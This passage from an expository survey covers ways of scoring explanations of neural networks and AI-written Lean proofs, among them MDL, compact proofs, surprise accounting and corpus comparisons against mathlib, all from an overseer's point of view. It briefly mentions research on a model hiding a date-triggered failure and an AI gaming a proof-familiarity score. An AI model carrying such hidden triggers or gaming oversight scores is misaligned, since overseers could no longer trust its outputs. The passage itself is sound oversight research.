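In general, if an author uses a cut u times and its proof has p symbols, the cut shortens the whole proof when (u − 1)·p is greater than u + 1. Aryal uses this rule to test the cuts in real Lean proofs. A cut used only once never passes, however long its proof. One with a 500-symbol proof saves nearly half the length from the second use onwards.

These savings appear only if the measure counts each lemma once, however often the proof uses it. Pudlak distinguishes proofs written as a sequence, where a line can reuse any earlier line, from proofs written as a tree, where each use needs its own copy. Rewriting a sequence as a tree can make the proof exponentially longer, so an overseer has to know which form a tool counts.

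A claim that a proof uses only once can still help the reader. In an eighty-page proof, the most useful sentence may be one on page 30 stating that the error term has been bounded, even if the argument uses that fact only once. Most cuts in mathlib are used only once, so people who write Lean proofs evidently think such claims are worth a few extra symbols.

In 1893, Gottlob Frege wrote that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard", in a passage that Buss quotes. He reasoned that an author can easily make a proof look short by skipping steps. A count of Lean tactics has a similar weakness.

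A proof's length also doesn't show how much a reader has to remember at once. Pudlak describes measuring this by the smallest blackboard on which someone could present the proof if they may erase each line after its last use. Suppose two proofs have 100 lines each. In the first, every line follows from the one before, so the blackboard needs room for only two lines. The second establishes 30 facts and keeps using all of them until the end, so the blackboard needs room for more than 30 lines. Most readers would probably find the first much easier to follow.

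## Description length applied to explanations of neural networks

Unlike a valid formal proof, an explanation of a neural network can be wrong about some inputs or internal parts. A useful score therefore has to penalize errors as well as length, as MDL does. Since 2024, researchers have tried MDL and several related scores on neural networks, most of which were very small.

### Features in a sparse autoencoder

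When a language model reads a token, which is a word or part of a word, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French".

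Researchers often treat sparsity, meaning a small number of active features, as a proxy for how easily people can understand an explanation. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) object that this favours ever wider dictionaries, because a dictionary with more features can usually reproduce the activations equally well with fewer of them active. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate feature for every pattern of activations, and exactly one is active each time. This is a lookup table, like the 100 stored sums in the earlier addition example.

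Their alternative is to count the bits someone would need to send the activations to another person by means of the dictionary. For each token, the sender has to identify the active features and state how strong each one is, which takes at most about

```
L0 × (B + log₂ D)
```

bits. L0 is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for the strength of each, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues take an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token, and allow 7 bits for each strength. Doubling the dictionary would add one bit per active feature, so it would shorten the description only if the number of active features fell from 65 to 62 or fewer.

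| What the sender transmits | Numbers per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | 5,376 |
| Features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry from a table of all possible 128-token texts | 1 | About 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the table of all texts, but that figure comes from multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the entry's number, whereas the formula adds them. After this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the table's is only about 1.4 times as long, rather than ten times. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose no information.

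These figures leave out the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit once. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 features with 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits. This adds 134 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, but only about 0.13 bits when spread over a billion. The table of all texts would have more entries than anyone could transmit, so counting the dictionary rules out the table far more decisively than the formula does.

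To see which width MDL selects in practice, the researchers trained autoencoders of many widths on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared only those that reproduced the images equally well. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The features of wider autoencoders looked like whole digits from the collection, while those of narrower ones looked like small fragments. Strokes seem the most natural of these, but this is the researchers' own impression from a sample of features, and they didn't test it with other readers.

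MDL can also help decide when a dictionary should have a separate feature for a combination of two others. Suppose that 10% of tokens come from French text and 10% from legal text. One dictionary has a feature for each. Another has three features: French only, legal only, and both. Splitting the features like this always makes the description sparser, because a token from a French contract activates one feature instead of two. By the paper's formulas, the number of bits depends on how often the two occur together:

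| Share of tokens that are both French and legal | Active features per token, two or three features | Bits per token, two or three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.94 or 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 or 0.12 | 0.94 or 0.69 |

At 1%, which is what one would expect if the two were unrelated, the extra feature isn't worth its cost. At 8%, it is.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require more than a short code, since a well-compressed file can be unreadable. A reader must also be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings. Otherwise, the reader might have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. They therefore use MDL to rank only the explanations that meet this requirement.

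### Splitting up the parameters

A dictionary of features describes the activations but not the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) instead applies MDL to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the parameters into components that add up to the original network. One component might hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, even if it is spread over several layers. Removing that component should change the output for a question about the sky and leave most other outputs unchanged.

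The method starts with arbitrary components and gradually adjusts them to reduce three penalties:

1. The first is the difference between the sum of the components and the network's actual parameters.
2. The second is the change in the output when only the few components that matter most for a given input are switched on.
3. The third is the complexity of those active components, measured by the total rank of their matrices.

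A matrix here is a table of parameters, and its rank is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. A 100-by-100 matrix normally takes 10,000 numbers to write down. If its rank is 1, every row is a multiple of the same row, and 200 numbers are enough. Rank changes in jumps, so it is hard to reduce by small adjustments, and the researchers use a smoother quantity instead.

Each penalty prevents a different trivial answer. A single component containing the whole network would do perfectly on the first two, but its rank would be as high as possible. Components with one parameter each would have a rank of 1, but the network would need a huge number of them for every input. The result depends on how heavily the researchers weight the penalties, and choosing those weights is another way of choosing a description language. Braun and colleagues list making the method more robust to such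 settings as one of the next steps.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose correct mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had room to keep separate. Another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three with a small error. This is good evidence that the score can favour the right explanation, but Braun and colleagues say that scaling the method beyond toy models is still a challenge. Nobody knows the correct mechanisms of a large language model, so it would also be harder to tell whether the method had found them.

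### Proofs about a network's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by what someone can prove with it. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or one that guarantees higher accuracy.

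"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs, and they all worked in much the same way. Each network gives every number a weight, called attention, that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The network then copies the number with the most attention.

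The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the particular network, and they measured the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
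| Avoid going through all combinations of three numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using which parts barely vary | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. To cover an input such as 50, 12, 7, 30, it considers inputs made up of only the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 50, 12, 12, 30. A network of this kind that gets all of these right must also get the original right.

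The last two rows show how much an explanation can contribute at the same proof length. Some quantities in the network depend strongly on one input number and hardly at all on another. A proof that uses this fact can calculate the main part accurately and assume the worst only about the small remainder, which doubles the guarantee. Proofs of a fixed length also tended to guarantee more for networks that more closely matched a simplified description of the attention. So the guarantee seems to measure faithfulness, at least for this task.

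The shortest proofs fail because of small errors that have no apparent pattern. A simplified description of a network leaves out many small numbers, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 10,000. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices. Simplifying their product causes only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately gives an error limit that is orders of magnitude too high, so the proof guarantees essentially nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small in practice.

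This method gives an overseer two numbers for each explanation and no way to convert one into the other. Someone who needs a guarantee of at least 90% can ignore the two shorter proofs in the table, however simple they are. The networks also had a single layer and performed a task that people already understood. The researchers say the proofs didn't lead to any fundamentally new insight into the networks, and they couldn't shorten the part about copying by much.

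### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because they have to rule out every unlucky combination of errors. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the work by Gross and colleagues, proposes a weaker kind of explanation. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if no pattern is known. ARC's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the network's real accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

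To score such an explanation, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation
```

The first term counts the coincidences identified in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given those coincidences. The two terms correspond closely to those of MDL.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The top and bottom halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

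1. Without any explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so 256 TRUE outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise.
2. The final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none, and in later layers the two halves match. This is a coincidence in 15 places, so it costs 15 bits. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.
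4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs 7 more bits for 7 pairs of gates. Together with the previous patterns, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and the output has to be TRUE.

| What the explanation has pointed out so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
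|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third stage adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves barely more than that. An overseer who rejected it as not worth the extra length would have missed the complete explanation, which takes only 7 more bits. A score like this is therefore safer for comparing finished explanations than for deciding whether to keep looking for a better one.

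ARC chose the gates in the top half at random, copied them to the bottom half with everything reversed, and connected the two halves with an OR gate. The 23 bits account for all the choices that made the output TRUE, so we have no reason to keep looking for a lower total. The corresponding figure would be much harder to work out for a network produced by a long training run.

The example also shows why an explanation of a circuit needs more than a short description of its behaviour. Ordinary MDL, applied to the 256 outputs, would select "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and matches every output. But this rule doesn't explain why the circuit's gates together always produce TRUE.

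The number of bits for each coincidence depends on the probabilities we assign in advance. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit if AND and OR are equally common, but only 0.15 bits if nine gates in ten are OR gates. These probabilities are known for a circuit that ARC designed itself, but there is no agreed list of them for the parts of a trained network, so we again face the problem of choosing a natural language.

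More recent work in this line of research has a goal that doesn't depend on such a choice. *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the research programme, describes the current goal as predicting the distribution of a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on random samples. Hilton (2025) describes ARC's experiments on transformers with one to four layers in *Low probability estimation*. The experiments concern failures too rare for random tests to find, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An overseer can test predictions about a network's outputs without first deciding how many bits an explanation has.

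### Rival explanations and the search for the smallest

A low score doesn't show that an explanation is the only good one. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several incompatible explanations can fit the same small network. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and gives TRUE when exactly one of them is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and give TRUE if it finds either. Both explanations predict all four outputs, but they describe different steps inside the network.

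If disabling individual parts of a network doesn't show which of two explanations is right, comparing their lengths may not help either, because length depends on the language in which they are written. A language with a single symbol for "A without B" favours the explanation that uses that concept by making it shorter.

There is also no general way to find the smallest explanation quickly. A circuit is a selection of a network's parts that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. Adolfi and colleagues found that searching for the smallest faithful circuit is often intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing is enough. A network with 1,000 parts has 2^1000 possible selections, so the smallest circuit found so far usually gives only an upper bound on the minimum size, as with programs and proofs. Braun and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because calculating exactly how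 much each component matters would require running the network once for every combination of components. With 100 components, this would take about 10^30 runs, so they estimate the values instead.

### Why a complete explanation may have to be long

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four things can't all be true at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. Since interpretability is hard to define, they require the explanation to be short instead. People can't take in an explanation that is too long, though a short one may still be unclear.

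An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the AI gives each possible answer. The file of the AI's parameters meets this condition. For a small language model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the file has 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the file would take about 14 years.

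The theorem concerns a question x and an answer y. If e is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x, then

```
−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)  ≥  C(y|x) + c
```

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives the answer y, so the first term is small if y is the right answer and the AI performs well. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. C(y|x) is a version of the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(y|x). The constant c is the same for every AI, question and answer. Averaging both sides over the questions and correct answers that occur in an environment gives the version for the whole environment.

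The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer:

1. The explanation takes at most L|e| bits, and the fixed program calculates the AI's probabilities from it.
2. A standard code uses these probabilities to give the answer y a codeword of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
3. The explanation, the codeword and a decoder together form a program that prints y when given x. The term with 2 log₂ pays for marking where the explanation ends.
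4. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y|x), so the total length must be at least that large, up to a constant.

Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of a million bits and the AI gives it with probability one half. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation at 7 bits per character then needs about 143,000 characters.

The inequality is weaker when many answers are acceptable. If the question asks for 1,000 random coin tosses, a typical answer has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a perfect AI gives each sequence a probability of 2^(−1000). The first term alone is therefore 1,000 bits, and the explanation can be as short as "all sequences are equally likely". Under the theorem, the explanation must be long only when the right answers are complex and the AI can still predict them well. Suzuki and Wang construct a case where the gap is arbitrarily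 large. It is a hypothesis that everyday language is such a case, and nobody can confirm it by calculation because C can't be computed. Suzuki and Wang support it by pointing out that text generation didn't work well enough until very large models arrived.

For a single question, the bound also can't be much higher than the length of the answer, since a program can always write the answer out. A 500-word reply has about 3,000 characters, so the theorem never requires its explanation to be much longer than that, and most people could read an explanation of that length. But an explanation of the whole AI has to cover every question. If we treat a million questions as one long question and their answers as one long answer, the same inequality can require a far longer explanation.

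Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. This seems reasonable for large language models, though the theorem doesn't cover explanations that are nearly faithful. The rule with six conditions that matches a loan model on 99% of applications could still be short and useful. Suzuki and Wang leave it to future work to determine how short such partial explanations can be. Like Kolmogorov complexity, their result doesn't account for computing time.

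### Which simplicity to count

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose judging explanations of networks by several "explanatory virtues" at once, including accuracy, precision, simplicity and whether the explanation describes causes inside the network. They rate compact proofs highly because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and because explanations that leave out the network's internal causes generally lead to guarantees too weak to be useful. Neither author is neutral, since Jaburi contributed one of the proofs in the work by Gross and colleagues and has since published on the method himself, and Ayonrinde led the work on MDL for autoencoders.

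They also call for a clearer definition of simplicity. The proofs about finding the largest of four numbers show why one is needed. Trying every input can be described in three words and carried out by a very short program, so it is probably the simplest of the proofs by description length, but it is by far the most complex by number of operations. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained and has to read off from the network. The count is about a billion for trying every input, about 16,000 for the second proof in the table and about 8,000 for the third. The second and third proofs differ by only a factor of about two on this measure, although one takes about 16 times as many operations as the other.

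The count an overseer should use depends on the explanation's purpose. The number of operations matters to an overseer who wants to repeat the check after every update to a network. If the overseer has to describe the network to a court, the number of unexplained values is probably more useful, because for each one they can only say that the network happens to contain it.

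## Measurements of AI-written formal proofs against human ones

Proof theory shows how much intermediate claims can shorten a proof in extreme cases. In an October 2026 preprint, Aryal measures how much they shorten the proofs that people and AI systems actually write. The main AI corpus is OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, which has 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. Aryal drew 97 projects at random, about as many as a laptop could handle, and compiled 96 of them, which contain about 36,000 theorems.

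Three smaller corpora come from other AI systems: a formalisation of results on sphere packing, solutions to the 2025 Putnam, and solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The human proofs come from mathlib and from two research projects, one on a theorem about Fourier series and one on turning a sphere inside out. Mathlib alone would be a poor baseline, because reviewers polish its proofs and contributors write lemmas for others to reuse. The research projects aim at particular results, as OpenAI's do.

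Aryal compiled everything against one version of mathlib. Names and lemmas change between versions, so some proofs no longer compiled, including 11% of the Putnam theorems, 20% of those on sphere packing and 67% of those from the IMO. One of the human projects lost 222 of its 4,898 theorems. Longer proofs failed more often, which biases the samples towards short ones.

### How closely the text follows mathlib

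The first measure uses only the source text and covers all 524 OpenAI projects. Aryal trained a very small language model on mathlib's code to predict each token from the four before it. A text's score is its code length under this model divided by its number of tokens.

| Source | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Mathlib, on text the model had not seen | 5.15 |
| Human research projects | 6.67 |
| OpenAI | 7.00 |

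The gap of 1.85 bits between OpenAI and mathlib means that the model assigns a typical OpenAI token a probability about 3.6 times lower than a typical mathlib token. Subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's median project scores higher in all 17 shared areas of mathematics with enough projects to compare.

But 76% of the gap comes from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions. Two proofs with identical steps get different scores if one author calls a hypothesis `hxz` and the other `final_bound`. Human research code also scores much closer to OpenAI's than to mathlib's, except for code that the researchers wrote to add to mathlib later. That code scores 5.15, the same as mathlib, although this figure comes from only two projects. The measure therefore mostly shows how well an author follows mathlib's house style.

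*Lean Census* found the same problem in other libraries. Under a similar model, two human-written libraries, for computer science and physics, took 9.8 and 8.8 bits per token to encode, while four AI-generated ones took between 7.9 and 9.4. By this measure, the human computer science library is less like mathlib than any of the AI-generated ones. An overseer who chose proofs by such a score would mainly reward familiar vocabulary.

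### Comparing steps instead of words

To avoid relying on names, Aryal used the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks and reduced each step to a "gesture". A gesture consists of the rule the step applies, the general form of the claims involved and how often the proof uses each hypothesis (never, once or more than once). For example, combining a = b with b = c to get a = c is the same gesture whatever a, b and c are.

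Aryal then used a standard measure of the difference between two distributions to compare the mix of gestures in OpenAI's projects with the mix in mathlib's. The difference was 280 bits, nearly six times the 49 bits that typically separate a random set of 96 mathlib projects from the rest of mathlib.

This figure was 316 bits when Aryal counted the tactics `omega` and `lia` as different gestures. Both prove simple claims about whole numbers, such as x + 1 ≤ y if x < y. Mathlib recently switched from `omega` to `lia`, while OpenAI's library still uses `omega`, which made the AI-written proofs look less like mathlib's for a reason unrelated to their mathematics. Counting the two tactics as one gesture removed 36 bits, nearly three quarters of the usual distance between a sample of mathlib and the rest.

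Tactics like `omega` also write a certificate, a detailed proof that their answer is right, into the proof term. Certificates make up 32% of the gestures in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in mathlib's. Collapsing each certificate into a single step lowers the distance between OpenAI's proofs and mathlib's to 182 bits, still 3.7 times the baseline. The same correction brings human research code about as close to mathlib as samples of mathlib are to each other.

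Some of the remaining distance may come from subject matter, which Aryal controlled for in the text study but not here. With automation removed entirely, OpenAI's proofs are most distinguished by long chains of lemmas about inequalities, and OpenAI's projects may contain more mathematics that needs such chains.

### Whether an intermediate claim shortens its proof

All of these scores depend on mathlib as the standard. Cuts allow Aryal to compare a proof with other versions of itself. For each proof term, the analysis counts the steps in the proof as written, in the cut-free version and in the best layout, which keeps only those of the author's cuts that save space. Three measures follow:

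```
cut compression     κ = log₂(cut-free size / written size)
compressibility     χ = log₂(cut-free size / best size)
layout redundancy   ρ = log₂(written size / best size)

κ = χ − ρ
```

A cut adds p + u + 1 steps to the written proof, where p is the number of steps in the claim's proof and u is the number of times the claim is used. Without the cut, the claim adds u·p steps. The best layout therefore keeps a cut only if it passes the earlier rule, (u − 1)·p > u + 1.

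Suppose two proofs each have 50 steps outside their intermediate claims. The first uses a claim with a 9-step proof three times and a claim with a 20-step proof once. The rule keeps the 9-step claim, since 2 × 9 is more than 4, and removes the other, since 0 × 20 is less than 2. The second proof uses two claims with 20-step proofs once each, so the rule removes both.

| | First proof | Second proof |
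|---|---|---|
| Written size | 50 + 13 + 22 = 85 | 50 + 22 + 22 = 94 |
| Cut-free size | 50 + 27 + 20 = 97 | 50 + 20 + 20 = 90 |
| Best size | 50 + 13 + 20 = 83 | 90 |
| Cut compression κ | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Compressibility χ | 0.22 | 0 |
| Layout redundancy ρ | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The second proof has a negative κ because it is larger with its claims than without them.

Some cut-free versions are far too large to write out. A few mathlib proofs have hundreds of nested cuts, and removing them would multiply the size by 2^300 or more. Aryal's program stores each repeated part once and counts its copies, so it can compute the exact size without writing out the whole proof.

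These are the results for proofs of at least ten steps, leaving out the IMO corpus, which had only 29:

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 |
| Proofs with a cut | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Proofs larger with their cuts than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Average layout redundancy, in bits | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.174 |

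The gap between 40% and 13% mostly reflects how often authors state intermediate claims, or cuts, since only a proof with a cut can be larger because of its cuts. Among proofs that have them, about 85% in OpenAI's library and about three quarters in mathlib are larger as a result, so human authors who state intermediate claims usually lengthen their proofs too.

A typical OpenAI proof is only about 5% larger than its best layout (a redundancy of 0.071 bits), compared with 1% for mathlib and 14% for the sphere-packing corpus.

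Nearly all of OpenAI's layout redundancy comes from claims that a proof uses exactly once. The score counts all of these claims as waste, even those that help a reader, and Aryal did not ask readers which proofs they found easier. An overseer who wants a short proof term can use the score as it is, but one who wants a readable proof would have to look at the claims.

### Repeated passages without a lemma

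An author can also make a proof too long by repeating an argument instead of proving it once and citing it. To measure this, Aryal removes every cut from a proof, searches the result for identical passages and calculates how much space one could save by naming those worth naming. Realised compression is the share of this saving that the author's own cuts achieve.

| Realised compression | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing |
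|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| Proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

The second row is the fairer comparison. Certificates contain a lot of repetition, and an author can't name a passage inside one. OpenAI's proofs call automation 21% of the time and mathlib's 4%, so the first row partly compares how often authors use these tactics. Without automation, human research code is close to mathlib, and OpenAI's proofs are still well behind both.

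In absolute terms, the cuts in OpenAI's library save slightly more than those in mathlib, an average of 0.035 bits per proof against 0.029 over all proofs. OpenAI's realised share is lower because its proofs contain much more repetition, with a possible saving of 0.115 bits against 0.039. Naming the repeated passages would at least halve the length that remains after the author's own cuts in about 1% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 0.1% of mathlib's.

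Mathlib also has some very repetitive proofs. Its proof that a particular 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps without cuts, and the author's layout doesn't reduce that number. Naming the repeated passages would reduce it to 21,052.

The search finds only identical passages, so it could miss most of the repetition in a proof that repeats an argument with different numbers. Mathematicians usually prove a lemma for every n and then apply it to several values. If an AI system instead wrote out the argument separately for twenty values of n, a reader would find the proof very repetitive, but the twenty arguments would not be identical.

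### What changed under the controls

OpenAI's proofs differ from mathlib's most obviously in length, with a median of 27 steps per theorem against 18.5. Longer proofs and unused hypotheses are not unique to AI systems, though. The human research projects have a median of 29 steps and leave slightly more hypotheses unused than OpenAI's proofs do.

Aryal attributes most of the extra length to automation. Among proofs of at least ten steps, a randomly chosen OpenAI project has longer proofs than a randomly chosen mathlib project 87% of the time. For proofs that call no automation, this falls to 73%, still noticeably above the 50% that would mean no difference.

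Two other early differences between OpenAI's proofs and mathlib's did not remain significant. OpenAI's proofs seemed slightly more compressible until Aryal set automation aside. They also seemed to gain more from lemmas shared across a project, but only until Aryal had compiled the projects beyond the first 67.

The finding that OpenAI's proofs contain more intermediate claims than human ones held up. They contain 1.20 per 100 steps, compared with 0.64 in human research code and 0.36 in mathlib, and the gap with mathlib is just as clear in proofs without automation.

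### How reliable the measurements are

The study has one author, Aryal, and its human research code comes from only two efforts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote all the analysis code. Aryal chose the questions, measures and controls, and published the code and results so that others can rerun the analysis.

Aryal also used theorems to test the program. One theorem is that removing a cut can create new cuts only if the claim contains an implication. In the first test, more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs seemed to violate this rule, so the program had to be wrong. For example, it didn't recognise "s is a subset of t" as an implication, which by definition means that if x is in s, then x is in t. After further corrections, the rule held for every proof in every corpus. Two separate methods of calculating cut-free sizes also agree on 98.5% of mathlib's proofs, and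 Aryal can explain the exceptions. These checks make counting errors less likely, but they don't help with the choice of corpora.

*Lean Census* provides a partial replication by counting intermediate claims in four AI-generated libraries that Aryal didn't study. It found between 0.81 and 3.22 claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written libraries. But the one-off proofs that mathlib's community archives outside the main library have 0.89 claims per theorem, a higher rate than in one of the AI-generated libraries. So a proof's purpose seems to explain part of the difference.

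Purpose doesn't explain every difference between the AI-generated and human-written libraries. The AI-generated libraries mark 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, which means that no other file can use them. The share is between 1% and 4% in the human-written libraries and the archive. This difference could matter to an overseer who wants to build on a result, and it can't be detected from a proof's length or its cuts.

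Comparing proofs of the same theorems best controls for subject matter. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to re-prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary prose. The models' average proof lengths ranged from 375 to 702 words, compared with 314 in Thomas Heath's English translation. Prose proofs don't use tactics, so automation isn't the only reason AI systems write longer proofs.

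About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% of Heath's. Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many such steps implicit. About 68% of the proofs by one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how detailed the citations were. Counting citations would rank Heath's version as simpler in many of these cases, even though the idea is the same. Li and colleagues compared the models with only one human text, so they can't say how much another human author would differ from Heath.

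### The statements that someone still has to read

Once Lean has accepted a proof, the overseer only has to check what it proves. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the size of this task for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the files with the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. By this count, someone who trusts Lean can skip more than 99.7% of the code.

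The short statement files are still difficult to read. They contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the release, and a reader has to compare each definition with the usual meaning of the term. The statement about one computational geometry problem comes with 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP, while a result in combinatorics needs only three. The number of new definitions would distinguish these two results much better than the size of their proofs does.

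One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. A public dispute over whether the construction met the conjecture's conditions was still unresolved after four weeks. According to Kallel and El Louadi, few people both know the field and read Lean fluently, and there was no public record of such a specialist settling what the statement meant. OpenAI's files list the whole release as "agent-reviewed".

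Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that bytes are a crude measure of reading effort and that their count of definitions doesn't weight them by difficulty. The count also doesn't show whether mathlib already had a suitable definition. A list of new definitions that duplicate something in mathlib would be more useful to an overseer, since each duplicate adds avoidable reading.

### How unusual a proof's route is

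Two proofs of similar length can differ in how familiar their methods are. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) estimates this familiarity from the lemmas a proof uses. It searches a version of mathlib from before the proof for the 32 theorems with the most similar statements. From the lemmas used in their proofs and broader patterns in the library, it estimates the probability p of each kind of lemma for the new theorem. The score is a weighted sum of −log p over the lemmas in the new proof, so a proof with unexpected lemmas scores high.

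Somani gave mathematicians 76 pairs of human-written topology proofs and asked which proof in each pair took the less standard route. The score agreed with the majority of three mathematicians on 53 pairs: 11 of the 12 that Somani had picked for their contrast, and 42 of the other 64. A language model agreed with the majority on 60 pairs, but the sample is too small to show that it is better than the score. The three mathematicians were unanimous on only 49 pairs. Somani first calculated the results with a fourth mathematician, then excluded that person, who had spent a median of about seven seconds on each pair.

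A larger difference between two scores gives some reason to trust the ranking more. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, the score's ranking matched the majority's on 16 of 19 pairs, compared with 12 of 19 in the quarter with the smallest. An overseer could use large differences to decide which proofs to show an expert first.

But a standard proof isn't necessarily simple, since a familiar method may need thousands of cases and an unexpected lemma may replace ten pages of routine calculation. Somani does not claim to measure simplicity, and warns that irrelevant rare lemmas or a long detour can raise a proof's score. If an overseer rewarded low scores, an AI system could learn to avoid helpful but unusual lemmas. Nobody has yet tested the score on several proofs of the same theorem, which is the comparison an overseer would need.

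Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, applied a related measure to a proof by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that more than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. The measure tests whether an automatic prover can rebuild a step from mathlib and whether the step's structure resembles anything in the library. A step counts as surprising if it fails either test. Of the proof's 2,399 steps, 1,992 received the highest score, so the measure could hardly distinguish most of them. One of these was an inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. It counted as surprising because nobody had yet added it to mathlib.

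## Experiments in making AI-written proofs simpler

An overseer who finds an AI-written proof too long can ask another AI system to rewrite it. This carries little risk for formal proofs if the theorem's statement stays fixed, because Lean checks each new version and the overseer can discard any that fail.

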